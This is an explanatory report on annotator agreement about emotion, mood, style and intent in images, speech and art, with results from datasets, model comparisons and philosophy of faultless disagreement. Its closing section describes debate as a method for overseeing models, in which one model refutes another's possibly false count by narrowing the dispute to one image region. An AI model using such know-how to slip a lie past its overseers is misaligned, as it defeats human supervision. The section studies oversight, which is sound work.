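For the EMOTIC dataset, Kosti and colleagues showed workers photographs of people in everyday settings, with one person framed in red, and asked what that person was feeling. Workers could tick any of 26 categories, from affection to yearning. Five annotators labelled each person in one part of the dataset, and their agreement averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

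That figure is low partly because of the form. In one photograph, annotators mostly agreed on affection and happiness, but only some ticked excitement, which the researchers also considered reasonable. With 26 boxes to consider, an annotator may leave one empty out of haste or caution, even if they see the person the same way as someone who ticked it. Some categories are also rarely ticked, and kappa tends to be low for rare labels even when annotators agree on most images, as with the cyclists' helmets.

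Workers also rated each person from 1 to 10 on valence (how positive the feeling is), arousal (how agitated the person is) and dominance (how much in control the person feels). The standard deviation of the ratings averaged 1.04 for valence, 1.57 for arousal and 1.84 for dominance. Workers therefore agreed most on valence, although ratings that cluster near the middle of a scale would also produce a small spread.

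Close-ups of faces give similar results. In *AffectNet* (2017), two annotators independently labelled 36,000 images and chose the same category for 60.7% of them. They agreed often on "happy" and least on "none", which the researchers attributed to very subtle expressions. The annotators also agreed more on valence than on arousal.

*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compares how often people agree when labelling faces and objects. Up to ten raters gave each of 3,572 small grey images of faces one of eight labels, and they were unanimous on 28.0%. For 10,000 small colour photographs of things such as cats and trucks, 51 raters were unanimous on 35.7%. These percentages understate the difference in agreement, because a group of 51 is far more likely to include a dissenter than a group of ten. If all the images in each set were equally difficult, these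 results would imply that a single rater gives the usual label about 88% of the time for faces and 98% for objects.

When raters disagreed about a face, they often split between "neutral" and either "sadness" or "contempt". Many of these disagreements may therefore be about how strong an expression has to be before it counts as an emotion.

### Plain faces and difficult ones

People agree much more about posed expressions. In *The Umeå University Database of Facial Expressions*, raters in a web survey interpreted the faces as intended 88% of the time on average. Five of the seven expressions scored above 90%, while fear scored 73% and sadness 78%. These are success rates, because the researchers knew which expression each person had tried to make.

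Someone told to look angry will probably make a face that others recognise as angry, but people who are angry in real situations are less likely to make one. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* used photographs of actors who posed in response to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency. Viewers also judged the faces differently when they could read the scenario.

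A box around a face can omit what viewers need to interpret the person's expression. Kosti and colleagues show a boy who looks surprised in a tight crop. In the full photograph, he is blowing out birthday candles and seems happy and excited.

Viewers can all agree about what someone feels and still be wrong. *Emotional expressions reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) challenges the common assumption that facial movements readily reveal a person's emotional state. The review covers more than 1,000 findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*. Datasets like EMOTIC record how annotators interpreted the people in the pictures, not what those people said they felt. Ten annotators could agree that a man is amused when he is only smiling for the camera.

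The evidence on differences between cultures is mixed. In *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, American participants and Hadza participants from Tanzania described six posed faces in their own words. The Americans were about equally consistent on all six. Among the Hadza, 65% called the scowling face angry, compared with the 16% expected by chance, but their consistency was no better than chance on four of the six faces.

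Other studies found more agreement. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed people's reactions to 2,185 videos in North America, Europe and Japan. Facial movements had largely the same meaning in all three places, though individuals varied greatly and many expressions were more subdued in Japan. *A cross-cultural study on emotion expression and the learning of social norms* found that people in Germany, Israel, Greece and the United States all rated angry faces as angrier than sad ones. Germans and Israelis saw the anger as more intense, but the facial expression affected ratings much more than the rater's country did.

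These results are compatible. The Hadza had to supply a word for an isolated face, while participants in the four-country study had the easier task of rating how angry a face looked. People in industrial countries have also seen many of the same films and photographs, so their agreement may be partly learned.

### What a picture brings to mind

In *WikiArt Emotions*, Mohammad and Kiritchenko (2018) listed several questions they could have asked people labelling paintings, including what the painter was trying to convey, what the people in the picture feel and what the observer feels. They chose to ask for all the emotions that the art "brings to mind".

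That is close to asking what a picture expresses, but it is deliberately broad. According to the instructions, a picture of a rich tyrant at a feast may bring to mind both the tyrant's conceit and the viewer's disgust. So one worker could tick a box because of how the tyrant feels, and another because of their own reaction.

About ten workers labelled each of 4,105 works, choosing from 19 groups of emotions plus "neutral". Fleiss' kappa, calculated separately for each emotion in each style of art, ranged from almost 0 to 0.31. It tended to be higher for basic emotions such as fear and happiness than for optimism or regret. Agreement was highest for works that show a face, lower for those that show only a body, and lowest for those with neither. For 823 works, or one in five, no emotion received votes from at least 40% of the workers.

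Words attached to a picture can change how people judge it. Workers judged the same work first without its title and later with it, and they chose exactly the same emotions both times in only 53% of cases. The title may not explain every change, since people also give different answers when they judge the same thing twice.

### What the viewer feels

*ArtEmis* (Achlioptas, Ovsjanikov and colleagues, 2021) asked viewers about their own reactions to art. At least five people looked at each of 80,031 artworks, chose the dominant emotion they felt from a list of eight emotions and "something else", and explained why. For 45.6% of the works, a majority chose the same emotion. If five people chose at random from the nine options, a majority would agree about 10% of the time.

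How often viewers agreed depended on the subject. A majority agreed on 60% of landscapes but only 32% of nudes. Some peaceful natural scenes made everyone feel content, and some dark pictures of pain or death made everyone sad.

*ArtEmis* also reports that 61% of works drew both positive and negative reactions. This is consistent with fairly strong agreement on whether a work is pleasant, because one dissenter is enough to put a work in this group. If every work drew positive reactions from 80% of viewers and negative reactions from the other 20%, a sample of five viewers would include both reactions about 67% of the time.

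In a further test, five new people judged each of 200 explanations from the dataset. For 97.5% of the explanations, the most common verdict was that the explanation was reasonable. For 51% of the explanations, however, the verdict was that it was reasonable but the judges would have reacted differently themselves.

This matters for any check that asks people to approve a label. *Attribute-Grounded Selective Reasoning for Artwork Emotion Understanding with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) had ten trained annotators assess GPT-4o's labels for paintings, and agreement with the emotion labels was 91.47%. People may accept "melancholy" for the street photograph, but accept "peaceful" just as readily if another model suggests it. This is another reason not to tell an independent checker the model's answer.

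### The same painting in three languages

*ArtECulture* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the reactions of native speakers of English, Chinese and Arabic to 6,792 artworks. An average of about 4.5 annotators per language reacted to each work, choosing from nine options much like those in ArtEmis. For a picture of a solitary person looking at the moon, Chinese speakers most often chose sadness, while English and Arabic speakers most often chose contentment.

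Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.306 and 0.324 within each language group. The researchers then compared the three groups' majority labels. All three matched for 13.6% of works and all three differed for 20.3%. Fleiss' kappa for these majority labels was only 0.088.

Small groups will sometimes produce different majorities by chance, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If 70% of people in every language would choose the same emotion for a given painting, three panels of five would all reach a majority for that emotion about 59% of the time. If the share were 60%, they would do so 32% of the time. Both figures are far above 13.6%.

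The cause may not be culture in general. About 70% of the newly recruited English speakers lived in the United Kingdom, and similar shares of the others lived in China and Egypt. Emotion words may also lack exact equivalents in the other languages.

The researchers kept a work only if a majority in each of the three groups agreed about it. In the older collection that supplied most of the works, only 43% of images had such a majority among English speakers and 40% among Arabic speakers. The alpha of about 0.31 therefore comes from works on which people agreed more than usual.

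### Voices and music

A model that labels a speaker's voice as angry can give a timestamp that covers the whole sentence. An independent checker can then hear all the evidence, but people who hear the same sentence often disagree about the emotion.

Acted speech again gives the highest agreement. For *EmoTale* (2025), Danish speakers enacted set emotions, and annotators labelled the emotion they thought each speaker intended. Kappa was between 0.71 and 0.85, both for two annotators' agreement with each other and for their agreement with the enacted emotion.

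*Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022) gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.48 for IEMOCAP, in which actors perform scripted and improvised conversations, and 0.23 for MSP-Podcast, which uses speech from podcasts. Agreement seems to fall as speech becomes more natural, although the datasets also differ in their lists of emotions and in how their annotators were recruited.

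Listeners can agree much more than this when the question is simpler. In *EMOVOME* (2024), a dataset of spontaneous speech, kappa between pairs of evaluators was 0.61 to 0.75 for valence but only 0.08 to 0.41 for arousal. Valence may be easier to judge because listeners can often tell from the words whether the news is good or bad. In IEMOCAP, by contrast, arousal was the only one of the three scales with high agreement.

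*Music and art* (2025) distinguishes the emotion that listeners perceive in music from the emotion it induces in them, so listeners can answer two different questions about the same passage. Someone can hear that a song is sad and find it comforting. If a model marks thirty seconds of the song as "melancholy," the listener knows where to listen but not which of the two emotions the label refers to.

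### Style from the catalogue or by eye

Unlike its mood, a work's style is often recorded in writing. Mohammad and Kiritchenko took the styles of their 4,105 works from the catalogue of WikiArt, an online collection that also lists each work's artist and year. Their workers labelled emotions but did not vote on style.

The catalogue rarely lists a work under more than one of the styles studied. The researchers chose 4,105 works from 22 style categories, and the category counts add up to 4,163, so at most 58 works (1.4%) appear under more than one of these styles. This overlap reflects how the catalogue files paintings and doesn't measure how often viewers would agree on a painting's style.

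A label such as "Northern Renaissance" depends on when and where the artist worked as well as on what is visible. If a modern painter imitated the period perfectly, viewers might agree on "Northern Renaissance", but the catalogue would correctly list the painting under a different label. A person who can't see a well-known painting can check such a label by looking up the artist and date, without a box or a crop.

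Labels given by eye describe how a work looks. In the check of GPT-4o's labels, the ten annotators agreed with 98.56% of its descriptions of visual attributes, compared with 91.47% of its emotion labels. Visible features may therefore be less open to dispute, but the figure again measures how many labels people accepted. The street photograph may have no catalogue entry, in which case "in a documentary style" depends on where each viewer draws the line between documentary and other photography.

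### Intent, usually without asking the maker

*Intentonomy* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports relatively high agreement on the intent behind photographs. Three workers examined each image, and Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.598. The dataset has 14,455 photographs and 28 intents, such as being in love, enjoying life or sharing feelings.

Workers saw a reference photograph beside four others. They read a story in which they had taken the reference photograph and wanted to post it on Instagram but couldn't, though they could post a substitute. They then had to select the photographs that clearly had a different intent, without naming the intent of any of them. Recognising that a business meeting is a poor substitute for a couple holding hands is easier than deciding why someone photographed the couple.

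The choice of material also made agreement easier. The researchers picked reference photographs that each showed only one motive. They started from a list of 161 human motives from psychology and left out some that a single image can't show, such as being on time. They also discarded about 5,000 of the 20,000 photographs because annotators found no intent in them. Workers had to pass a qualification test, and the researchers later limited the task to the best annotators.

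The pictures came from Unsplash, a free photo website, and nobody asked the photographers what they had intended. The story about Instagram was imaginary. Jia and colleagues state that the labels record the viewer's opinion. One of the researchers labelled the photographs used to test models, and that person's opinion served as the correct answer.

*Multi-Grained Compositional Visual Clue Learning for Image Intent Recognition* (2025) describes MDID, a set of 1,299 Instagram posts with eight possible labels for the author's intent. Intent labels can be more informative when they take the caption into account, but people aren't always candid in captions about why they posted a picture.

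Advertisements are easier in one respect, because viewers know the maker wants to sell something. But they may still disagree about whether a car advertisement is meant to make buyers feel safe or make their neighbours envious. Jia and colleagues mention earlier research on the topics, sentiment and intent of advertisements.

Asking searchers themselves can help annotators agree on the intent behind an image search. For *Why People Search for Images using Web Search Engines* (2017), three annotators sorted searches into three kinds of intent. Fleiss' kappa was 0.673 for cases from a survey of people who had made the searches, and at least two annotators agreed on 203 of the 211 cases. Kappa was 0.375 when the same annotators had only logs of what users had typed and done.

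The two sets contained different searches, so the logs may also have included harder cases. But the researchers concluded that the queries alone did not fully reveal what users wanted. A photograph similarly leaves out its maker's purpose.

### Do models reproduce the spread of human answers?

Models can give the same label to a face that people label differently. Singh and Pakrashi trained eight image classifiers on the majority label for each face and compared the classifiers' answers with the raters' votes.

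| | All eight models agree | Models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| All raters agree | 815 faces | 186 faces |
| Raters disagree | 1,195 faces | 1,376 faces |

The models were unanimous on 81% of the faces that raters agreed on unanimously, and on 46% of the faces that raters disagreed about. Disagreement between models is therefore some evidence of disagreement between people. But raters had disagreed about 59% of the faces that all the models agreed on, so an overseer can't infer from the models' agreement that people would agree too.

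This is partly due to the training. If seven raters called a face surprised and three called it afraid, the models learned only "surprise". The models are also small classifiers, not vision-language models that can describe several possible interpretations. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) finds a similar weakness in language models that label emotions in text.

Chen and colleagues tested how well 16 vision-language models could predict the majority reaction in each of their three language groups, telling the models which group was meant. The table also shows the average share of annotators who chose their own group's majority emotion.

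| | English | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators who chose the majority emotion | 70.8% | 76.3% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.2% | 50.8% | 39.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.2% | 51.3% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 41.8% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B after fine-tuning | 67.2% | 76.9% | 61.6% |

The comparison favours the annotators because their own votes helped decide the majority. Even so, the three general-purpose models were much worse at predicting Arabic speakers' reactions than English speakers', and all 16 models did best on English. Newer models exist, but to do better they would need to have learned more about how these groups react, not just become better at recognising what is in a painting.

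Fine-tuning on the dataset brought a small open model close to the level of a typical annotator. The model must also have learned differences between the groups. A single answer per painting can match all three groups on 13.6% of paintings, at most two on 66.1%, and only one on 20.3%. A model that gave every group the same answer could therefore score at most 64.4% across the full dataset. The fine-tuned model scored 68.5% on its test set.

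Predicting the most common reaction is still easier than predicting how many people will have each one. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (2026) describes a model that lists several interpretations of a picture and estimates how many people will choose each. For a landscape with a ruined city, it predicted that 41% of Arabic-speaking annotators would choose awe, but 80% did. It also predicted 37% for an interpretation that led to sadness, which nobody chose. It was closer on a portrait of a dog, where it predicted that 56% of Chinese speakers would choose contentment and 50% did.

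Such a comparison needs many annotators. If the 80% represents four people out of five, a true share of 41% would still produce at least four votes for awe about one time in ten. Some datasets can't show the spread. In *FindingEmo* (2024), for example, each of 25,869 images has one annotator.

How a model describes mood can also depend on the user's prompt. In *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026) asked 15 models to describe 200 synthetic photographs of people, with and without a suggestion that the person might have a disability. In one example, the image was described as a person working at a desk in a calm, professional setting. When the prompt mentioned mental health and behavioural disorders, the same person was described as withdrawn and tense.

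A language model compared the two descriptions and looked for new interpretations without visible support. It found them in 3% to 94% of pairs, depending on which model wrote the descriptions. GPT-4o had the lowest figure, but it also wholly or partly declined to describe the person in 42% of cases. The judging model saw only the text, so it measured how the descriptions changed, not whether they were accurate. The risk for an overseer without the image is that a model may repeat the overseer's own suggestion as if it had seen it in the picture.

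### Comparing the figures

Many of these agreement scores measure different things, so ranking the claims by them could be misleading. The 60.7% agreement in AffectNet would give a kappa of 0.56 if chance agreement were 10%, or 0.44 if it were 30%. Unanimity becomes rarer as researchers add annotators, and a majority is easier to reach when there are fewer options. Even two values of kappa may not be comparable if one comes from ticking boxes and the other from choosing a single label, or if one dataset contains only clear cases.

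| Material | What people judged | Annotators per item | Result | Why comparison is difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in photographs, EMOTIC | What the person feels | 5 | Fleiss' kappa about 0.3 | 26 boxes, any number of ticks |
| Faces, *AffectNet* | The expression | 2 | 60.7% agreement | No correction for chance |
| Faces, Singh and Pakrashi | The expression | Up to 10 | 28.0% unanimous | Depends on the number of raters |
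| Posed faces, *The Umeå University Database of Facial Expressions* | The intended expression | Web survey | 88% correct | Success rate on posed faces |
| Art, Mohammad and Kiritchenko | Emotions it brings to mind | About 10 | Fleiss' kappa from near 0 to 0.31 | Separate score for each emotion and style |
| Art, Achlioptas and colleagues | The viewer's main emotion | At least 5 | Majority on 45.6% of works | Share of works, not a chance-corrected score |
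| Art, Chen and colleagues | The emotion evoked, within one language | About 4.5 | Alpha 0.31 to 0.32 | Only works with a majority in every group |
| Art, Chen and colleagues | The same, between languages | 3 group labels | Fleiss' kappa 0.088 | Compares majorities, not individuals |
| Acted speech, *EmoTale* | The intended emotion | 2 | Kappa 0.71 to 0.85 | Includes comparisons with the enacted emotion |
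| Conversations and podcasts, *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* | The speaker's emotion | Several | Fleiss' kappa 0.48 and 0.23 | Different kinds of speech and annotators |
| Spontaneous speech, *EMOVOME* | Valence; arousal | Pairs of evaluators | Kappa 0.61 to 0.75; 0.08 to 0.41 | Broad scales, not named emotions |
| Style of art, Mohammad and Kiritchenko | Nothing, as labels came from a catalogue | None | No agreement score | Records can't show agreement by eye |
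| Photographs, Jia and colleagues | Which images clearly differ in intent | 3 | Fleiss' kappa 0.598 | Comparisons with deliberately plain examples |
| Image searches, *Why People Search for Images using Web Search Engines* | The searcher's intent, from a survey; from logs | 3 | Fleiss' kappa 0.673; 0.375 | Different searches, and intent to find an image, not make one |

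## Does lasting disagreement show that there is no right answer?

Agreement about mood is low, but lasting disagreement about a claim does not show that it has no right answer, nor does agreement show that it has one.

### A dress of known colour

In February 2015, a photograph of a dress spread online because some people saw the dress as white and gold and others as blue and black. The dress is blue and black, according to *Blue-Black or White-Gold?*. In *Striking individual differences in color perception uncovered by 'the dress' photograph*, Lafer-Sousa, Hermann and Conway (2015) had 1,401 people describe its two colours in their own words.

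| Description | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Blue and black | 57% |
| White and gold | 30% |
| Blue and brown | 11% |
| Something else | 2% |

Two people picked at random from this group would give the same description only about 43% of the time. If researchers asked panels of ten such people and required nine matching answers, about 3% of the panels would pass.

When the researchers retested 28 people three to five days later, 25 reported the same colours as before, so carelessness doesn't explain the split. Nor was it only a difference in vocabulary, because people who said "white and gold" also picked different colours from a palette than people who said "blue and black". The form of the question may have sharpened the division, though. Scientific American's *How "The Dress" Became an Illusion Unlike Any Other* describes an experiment in which students' colour matches spread along a continuum,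 while the names they gave fell into two main groups. The larger study found three groups in the matches themselves, but a fuller analysis of the data in Lafer-Sousa and Conway's *#TheDress* (2017) found two categories, white and gold or blue and black, with blue and brown as a transition state.

The usual explanation is that viewers assume different lighting. The pixels are brown and blue. Someone who assumes bluish daylight attributes the blue to the light and sees a white dress, while someone who assumes a yellowish lamp sees a blue one. To test this, Lafer-Sousa and colleagues pasted the dress onto a model and tinted the whole scene, including her skin, to make the lighting obvious. Most people then saw the colours expected under that lighting.

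Whether the dress is blue and black has a right answer, which someone who has the dress can check, but the photograph alone may not settle it. Disagreement about how many objects an image shows is a clearer example of something the image does settle, since people who miss an apple in plain view could find it by looking again.

The dress also undermines a more refined version of the inference, that a claim has no right answer if people's responses depend on who they are. Older people and women were more likely to see white and gold. The odds of seeing white and gold rather than blue and black rose by about 2% per year of age, so they were about 1.8 times as high at 50 as at 20. But the colour of the fabric doesn't depend on the viewer's age.

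### Agreeing on a wrong answer

The Müller-Lyer illusion consists of two lines of the same length, one ending in arrowheads and the other in fins that open outwards. Most people judge the one with open fins to be longer. Ten annotators could easily agree on this, and a ruler would show that all ten were wrong. *Explaining #theShoe based on the optimal color hypothesis* points out that ordinary colour illusions deceive different people in the same way, which is why the disagreement over the dress surprised vision scientists.

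Majority opinion is not a reliable guide to the right answer either. *Segregation Analysis Suggests That a Genetic Reason May Contribute to "the Dress" Colour Perception* reports that more people chose white and gold than blue and black in an early Twitter poll, although the dress is blue and black. The survey's majority happened to be right, but it depended partly on the display, because people were more likely to see white and gold when the picture was larger.

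Lasting disagreement is still evidence that a claim has no right answer, but it is weaker evidence when the claims that do have one are hard to judge. Suppose that 70 of 100 claims have a right answer and 30 don't, and that people keep disagreeing about 7 of the 70 and 24 of the 30. A claim that people still dispute then has a 24 in 31 chance, or 77%, of having no right answer. If the 70 were as hard as counting albatrosses from space, and people kept disagreeing about 42 of them, the chance would fall to 24 in 66, or 36%.

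### Three reasons an answer can be open

A claim can be underdetermined for three different reasons, and only one of them might mean that there is no fact to find.

| What leaves the answer open | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The wording | "The plant is to the right of the bench", with no viewpoint given | A more exact claim |
| A fact outside the image | "The photographer meant to mock the man" | A letter from the photographer |
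| The viewer's response | "The scene is melancholy" | Possibly nothing |

When people disagree because a claim is worded ambiguously, each precise version of the claim may have a clear answer. For example, the plant is to the right of the bench from the viewer's perspective and to the left from the seated man's.

A fact outside the image can exist even if nobody ever learns it. If the photographer died without explaining the picture, viewers may argue about it forever, but their disagreement doesn't change what the photographer had in mind. But if the photographer had mixed motives or none in particular, even a complete record of their thoughts might not give a yes-or-no answer. The same is true of the feelings of the man on the bench.

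A claim can be open for several reasons at once. With "the scene is melancholy", what the man in the picture feels is a fact outside the image, while what the picture expresses or makes people feel depends more on the viewer. Naming the viewers can turn the claim into an ordinary factual one. For example, a survey could test whether most adults in Cairo would call the photograph melancholy. But people who call a scene melancholy don't usually mean to predict a survey result, so the more exact claim may not be what they meant.

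### Can two people disagree without either being wrong?

Philosophers have argued about this mostly with examples from food and art. Kölbel (2004), in *Faultless Disagreement*, defines a faultless disagreement as one in which one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. Most people, he thinks, accept that this happens with taste. There is a short argument that it never does. Suppose Ana believes that the scene is melancholy and Ben believes that it isn't:

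1. If the scene is melancholy, what Ben believes is not true.
2. If the scene is not melancholy, what Ana believes is not true.
3. It is a mistake to believe something that is not true.
4. So either Ana or Ben has made a mistake.

The argument works equally well for any subject, which Kölbel sees as a difficulty. Someone who simply accepts it still has to explain why people treat some disagreements differently from others. Two people who disagree about how many chairs are in a room assume that at least one of them has miscounted, and it makes sense to count again, but two people who disagree about whether sardines are tasty don't assume that either of them is mistaken.

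One way to avoid the conclusion is to say that Ana means "melancholy to me" and Ben means "not melancholy to me". Both can then be right, but they no longer disagree. Kölbel also thinks this reading changes what people believe. Suppose someone believes on Monday that Matisse is better than Picasso, then studies some paintings and changes their mind by Wednesday. They can now say that Monday's belief was false, even though they did prefer Matisse on Monday. If "Matisse is better" meant only "I prefer Matisse", Monday's belief would have been true.

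Kölbel prefers to change step 3. On his view, it is a mistake to believe something that is not true from one's own perspective. The rules for using the word "chair" require everyone's perspective to give the same count, so a disagreement about chairs always involves a mistake. Calling sardines tasty, however, normally goes with wanting to eat them, and people differ in what they want to eat, so it would be odd to require them all to reach the same verdict.

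Realists reply that a disagreement can be blameless without both people being right. Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, argues that in some cases of faultless disagreement one person believes something false, but both have followed the norms for forming beliefs. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, also holds that faultless disagreement about taste is compatible with realism. Kölbel objects to such views that a person who has all the relevant evidence and reasons perfectly shouldn't end up with a false belief, or should at least have withheld judgment. That objection doesn't apply to the dress, because people who saw white and gold used their eyes properly and got the wrong answer because the evidence in the photograph was poor. It is stronger for melancholy, where nobody can say what further evidence Ana or Ben lacks.

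John MacFarlane, another relativist, agrees that the disagreement disappears if "tasty" means "tasty to me". In *Relativism and Disagreement* (2006), he compares this to two people saying "My name is John" and "My name is not John". He also argues against treating deliciousness as an objective property. If it were one, most of us would be taste-blind, as some people are colour-blind. But colour-blind people are cautious about calling things red or green, whereas people call food delicious without worrying that others disagree. Annotators can't rely on such confidence to show that a property isn't objective, because people were also very sure about the colour of the dress.

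MacFarlane's own version of relativism differs from Kölbel's over whose taste determines whether a claim about taste is accurate. MacFarlane (2021), in *Baghramian and Coliva, Relativism*, explains that it is the taste of the person assessing the claim, even if someone else made it. An adult who no longer likes fish sticks should therefore take back the childhood claim that they are delicious, although the child was entitled to make it. Ana can say that Ben is wrong about the scene, and also that Ben's claim is accurate as Ben assesses it.

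Maria Baghramian and Annalisa Coliva object that two people who understood this would declare a draw and stop arguing. MacFarlane replies that people can stop arguing and still disagree. He accepts that a disagreement about taste differs from one about the age of the earth, since people resolve it by cultivating their tastes rather than by uncovering new facts.

In a 1757 essay on the standard of taste, David Hume argued that some people perceive qualities that others miss. He retold a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. One detects leather and the other iron, and the company laughs at both until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap. Hume took the shared verdict of good judges as the standard of taste, and he said such judges have keen perception, practice, wide experience for comparison, good sense and no prejudice.

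If Hume is right, disagreement among ten hurried annotators about a photograph is weak evidence that there is no right answer, because practised viewers might agree. But someone has to pick the practised viewers without looking at their verdicts, or their agreement is guaranteed. Even then, a relativist could say that they agree because their training gave them the same taste. Hume himself accepted that no judge could settle some differences, which he attributed to temperament and to the customs of different times and countries.

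In his 1994 book on vagueness, Timothy Williamson defends the much stricter view that vague words have exact limits, but nobody can know where they are. On this view, there is some distance, perhaps 4.31 metres, at which a plant is near a bench, while a plant one millimetre further away is not. The best argument for this is that the alternative leads to a contradiction. If "the plant is near the bench" is neither true nor false, then the plant isn't near, because the sentence isn't true, and it also isn't the case that the plant isn't near, because the sentence isn't false. He argues that we can't know the limit because it depends on how people use the word. If people had used "near" slightly differently, its limit would have moved slightly without anyone noticing. Someone who guessed the limit correctly would therefore be right by luck and still wouldn't know where it is.

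Many philosophers find it incredible that loose everyday usage could fix a limit to the millimetre. Williamson answers that usage may determine meaning in ways too complicated for anyone to trace. His view also applies to borderline cases of melancholy, so one side would be right about whether the street photograph is melancholy, but nobody could ever find out which.

A lasting six-to-four split among ten annotators is compatible with all these positions. A relativist expects the split, Hume would look for better judges, and Williamson would say that one side is wrong. We can't use agreement figures to decide between these positions, although Hume's view suggests testing whether the split shrinks as people gain practice.

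### Coders and cataloguers

Researchers who label texts and pictures met the same problem long before vision-language models existed. In content analysis, people called coders sort texts, pictures or recordings into categories. The method traditionally separates manifest content, which is on the surface, from latent content, which takes interpretation. *Content Analysis* (2019) uses the terms of service of a platform such as Instagram as an example. A coder can count statements about licences and sharing, but has to interpret what they amount to before labelling them "appropriation".

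In 1999, James Potter and Deborah Levine-Donnerstein divided latent content into two kinds, pattern and projective. With pattern content, the meaning is in the material, and coders find it by combining cues. They might decide that the man on the bench is dressed for business from his jacket, tie and shoes, although none of these is enough alone. With projective content, coders supply much of the meaning from their own experience, as when they judge whether a scene is funny.

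When coders answer questions about a pattern, a researcher can compare their answers with a standard set by experts, and the coders may all be wrong by that standard. For projective content, the main standard is the coders' shared judgement, so when they disagree, there may be no separate standard that shows who was right.

Sara Shatford made a related distinction for picture libraries in 1986. *Providing Subject Access to Images* (Collins, 1998) summarises it as the difference between what a picture is *of* (its objects, creatures and events) and what it is *about* (the ideas it conveys). The street photograph is of a man, a bench and some apples, and is perhaps about loneliness. Shatford's paper became a standard reference, and the indexing guidelines in *Thesaurus for Graphic Materials I* recommend it for in-depth treatment.

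The distinction between what a picture is "of" and what it is "about" doesn't exactly match the distinction between determinate and underdetermined claims. In *Subject Access to Art Images*, Shatford (writing later as Sara Shatford Layne) describes a manuscript painting that is of a fifteenth-century French city but about the Roman siege of Jerusalem. That it is about Jerusalem is a matter of record rather than taste. She also asks whether a photograph of the interior of Wells Cathedral is about peace, timelessness or oppressive severity, and suggests that the answer may depend on the viewer's background. What a picture is about can therefore be a fact outside the image or a response to it. Mood is also hard to classify. The older scheme that Shatford built on groups a cosy atmosphere with the house itself, as something anyone with everyday experience can recognise, even though the atmosphere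 is more subjective.

Cataloguers can't simply leave out the subjective part of a picture's description. Collins mentions someone who wanted a "warm" picture of a nurse, mother and baby for a public health journal. Shatford advised cataloguers to admit that such labels are subjective and will be inconsistent, and to use them where they help people find pictures.

### Classifying a claim

Someone who has several annotators and wants to know why they disagree can go through these steps in order:

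1. Make the wording exact, so that everyone answers the same question.
2. Ask what would settle the claim, and whether it is in the image, outside it, or nothing that anyone can name.
3. Remove mistakes by having annotators explain their answers, compare evidence and answer again later. Bring in an expert if the claim needs one.
4. Check any answer they agree on by a method that doesn't rely on the same impression, such as a ruler.
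5. If they still disagree, find out whether they dispute what is in the picture or only what to make of it.

Following the steps in this order saves work. With the dress, step 1 separates "the fabric is blue" from "the fabric looks blue to me", and step 2 shows that someone can check the fabric's colour by looking at the garment itself, so collecting more votes on the photograph would not help.

In an invented example, ten annotators judge two claims about the street photograph, "there are 25 apples" and "the scene is melancholy". Agreement on a claim is the share of the 45 possible pairs of annotators who give the same answer.

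| Stage | Number of apples | Is the scene melancholy? |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | One 23, three 24s, four 25s, one 26, one 27 (20% agreement) | Six yes, four no (47%) |
| After exact wording | One 23, three 24s, six 25s (40%) | Five yes, five no (44%) |
| After removing mistakes | Ten 25s (100%) | Six yes, four no (47%) |

At first the annotators agree more about the mood than about the apples, partly because the mood question has only two possible answers. Sorting the claims by initial agreement would put them in the wrong order.

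The exact wording of the apple question excludes reflections and pictures of apples. The annotators who answered 26 and 27 had counted a reflection in a shop window, and one of them had also counted an apple painted on the crate. The photograph shows everything else needed to settle the count. The annotators then mark the apples they counted and compare marks, and the four with low totals find apples they had missed. Since all ten could still have missed the same apple, one annotator searches an enlarged copy strip by strip and finds no more. The count is determinate, and the answer is 25.

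If one annotator had insisted that a red sliver behind the crate was part of a ball, the image would still have shown at least 24 apples. The sliver's identity would be a fact that this image could not settle, though a photograph from another angle might.

To settle the claim about mood, the annotators agree to judge whether the picture expresses melancholy, regardless of what the man feels. Two who had answered yes because the man looked sad now say no, and one who had answered no because the picture didn't sadden her now says yes. Nobody can name anything that would settle the claim. A letter from the photographer could show that he or she meant the picture to express melancholy, but not that it does. One annotator then admits to overlooking the man, and changes from no to yes.

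The other nine keep their answers when asked again two weeks later. All ten accept that the sky is grey, that the man is sitting apart and that the cyclists are laughing, but they weigh these details differently. The claim therefore provisionally counts as dependent on the viewer. If a group of experienced photographers all said yes, Hume would count the other four as poor judges of photographs, while a relativist would ask where the photographers had learned to see grey skies that way.

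## How can a claim be overseen when it has a right answer but no region shows it?

If a model counts 24 apples in a photograph and marks each one correctly, the marks don't show an overseer whether it missed any. A second model can help by replying "25, because you missed the apple here" and giving coordinates. The overseer can then check one crop for an unmarked apple instead of searching the whole photograph.

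One way to oversee such a claim is debate, in which two models argue for different answers and an overseer decides between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Claims about exact counts and absences are promising cases because a single counterexample can refute them.

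### From the whole picture to one place

An opponent can locate an error even if the first model gives no marks. Suppose the photograph is 1,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high, and the first model counts 24 apples. It must then give a count for each half, such as 14 on the left and 10 on the right. If 24 is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and the opponent names it. The first model splits that half in two and counts each part, and the opponent again picks the part with the error. Ten rounds reduce the dispute to a patch about 31 pixels across, roughly the size of one apple.

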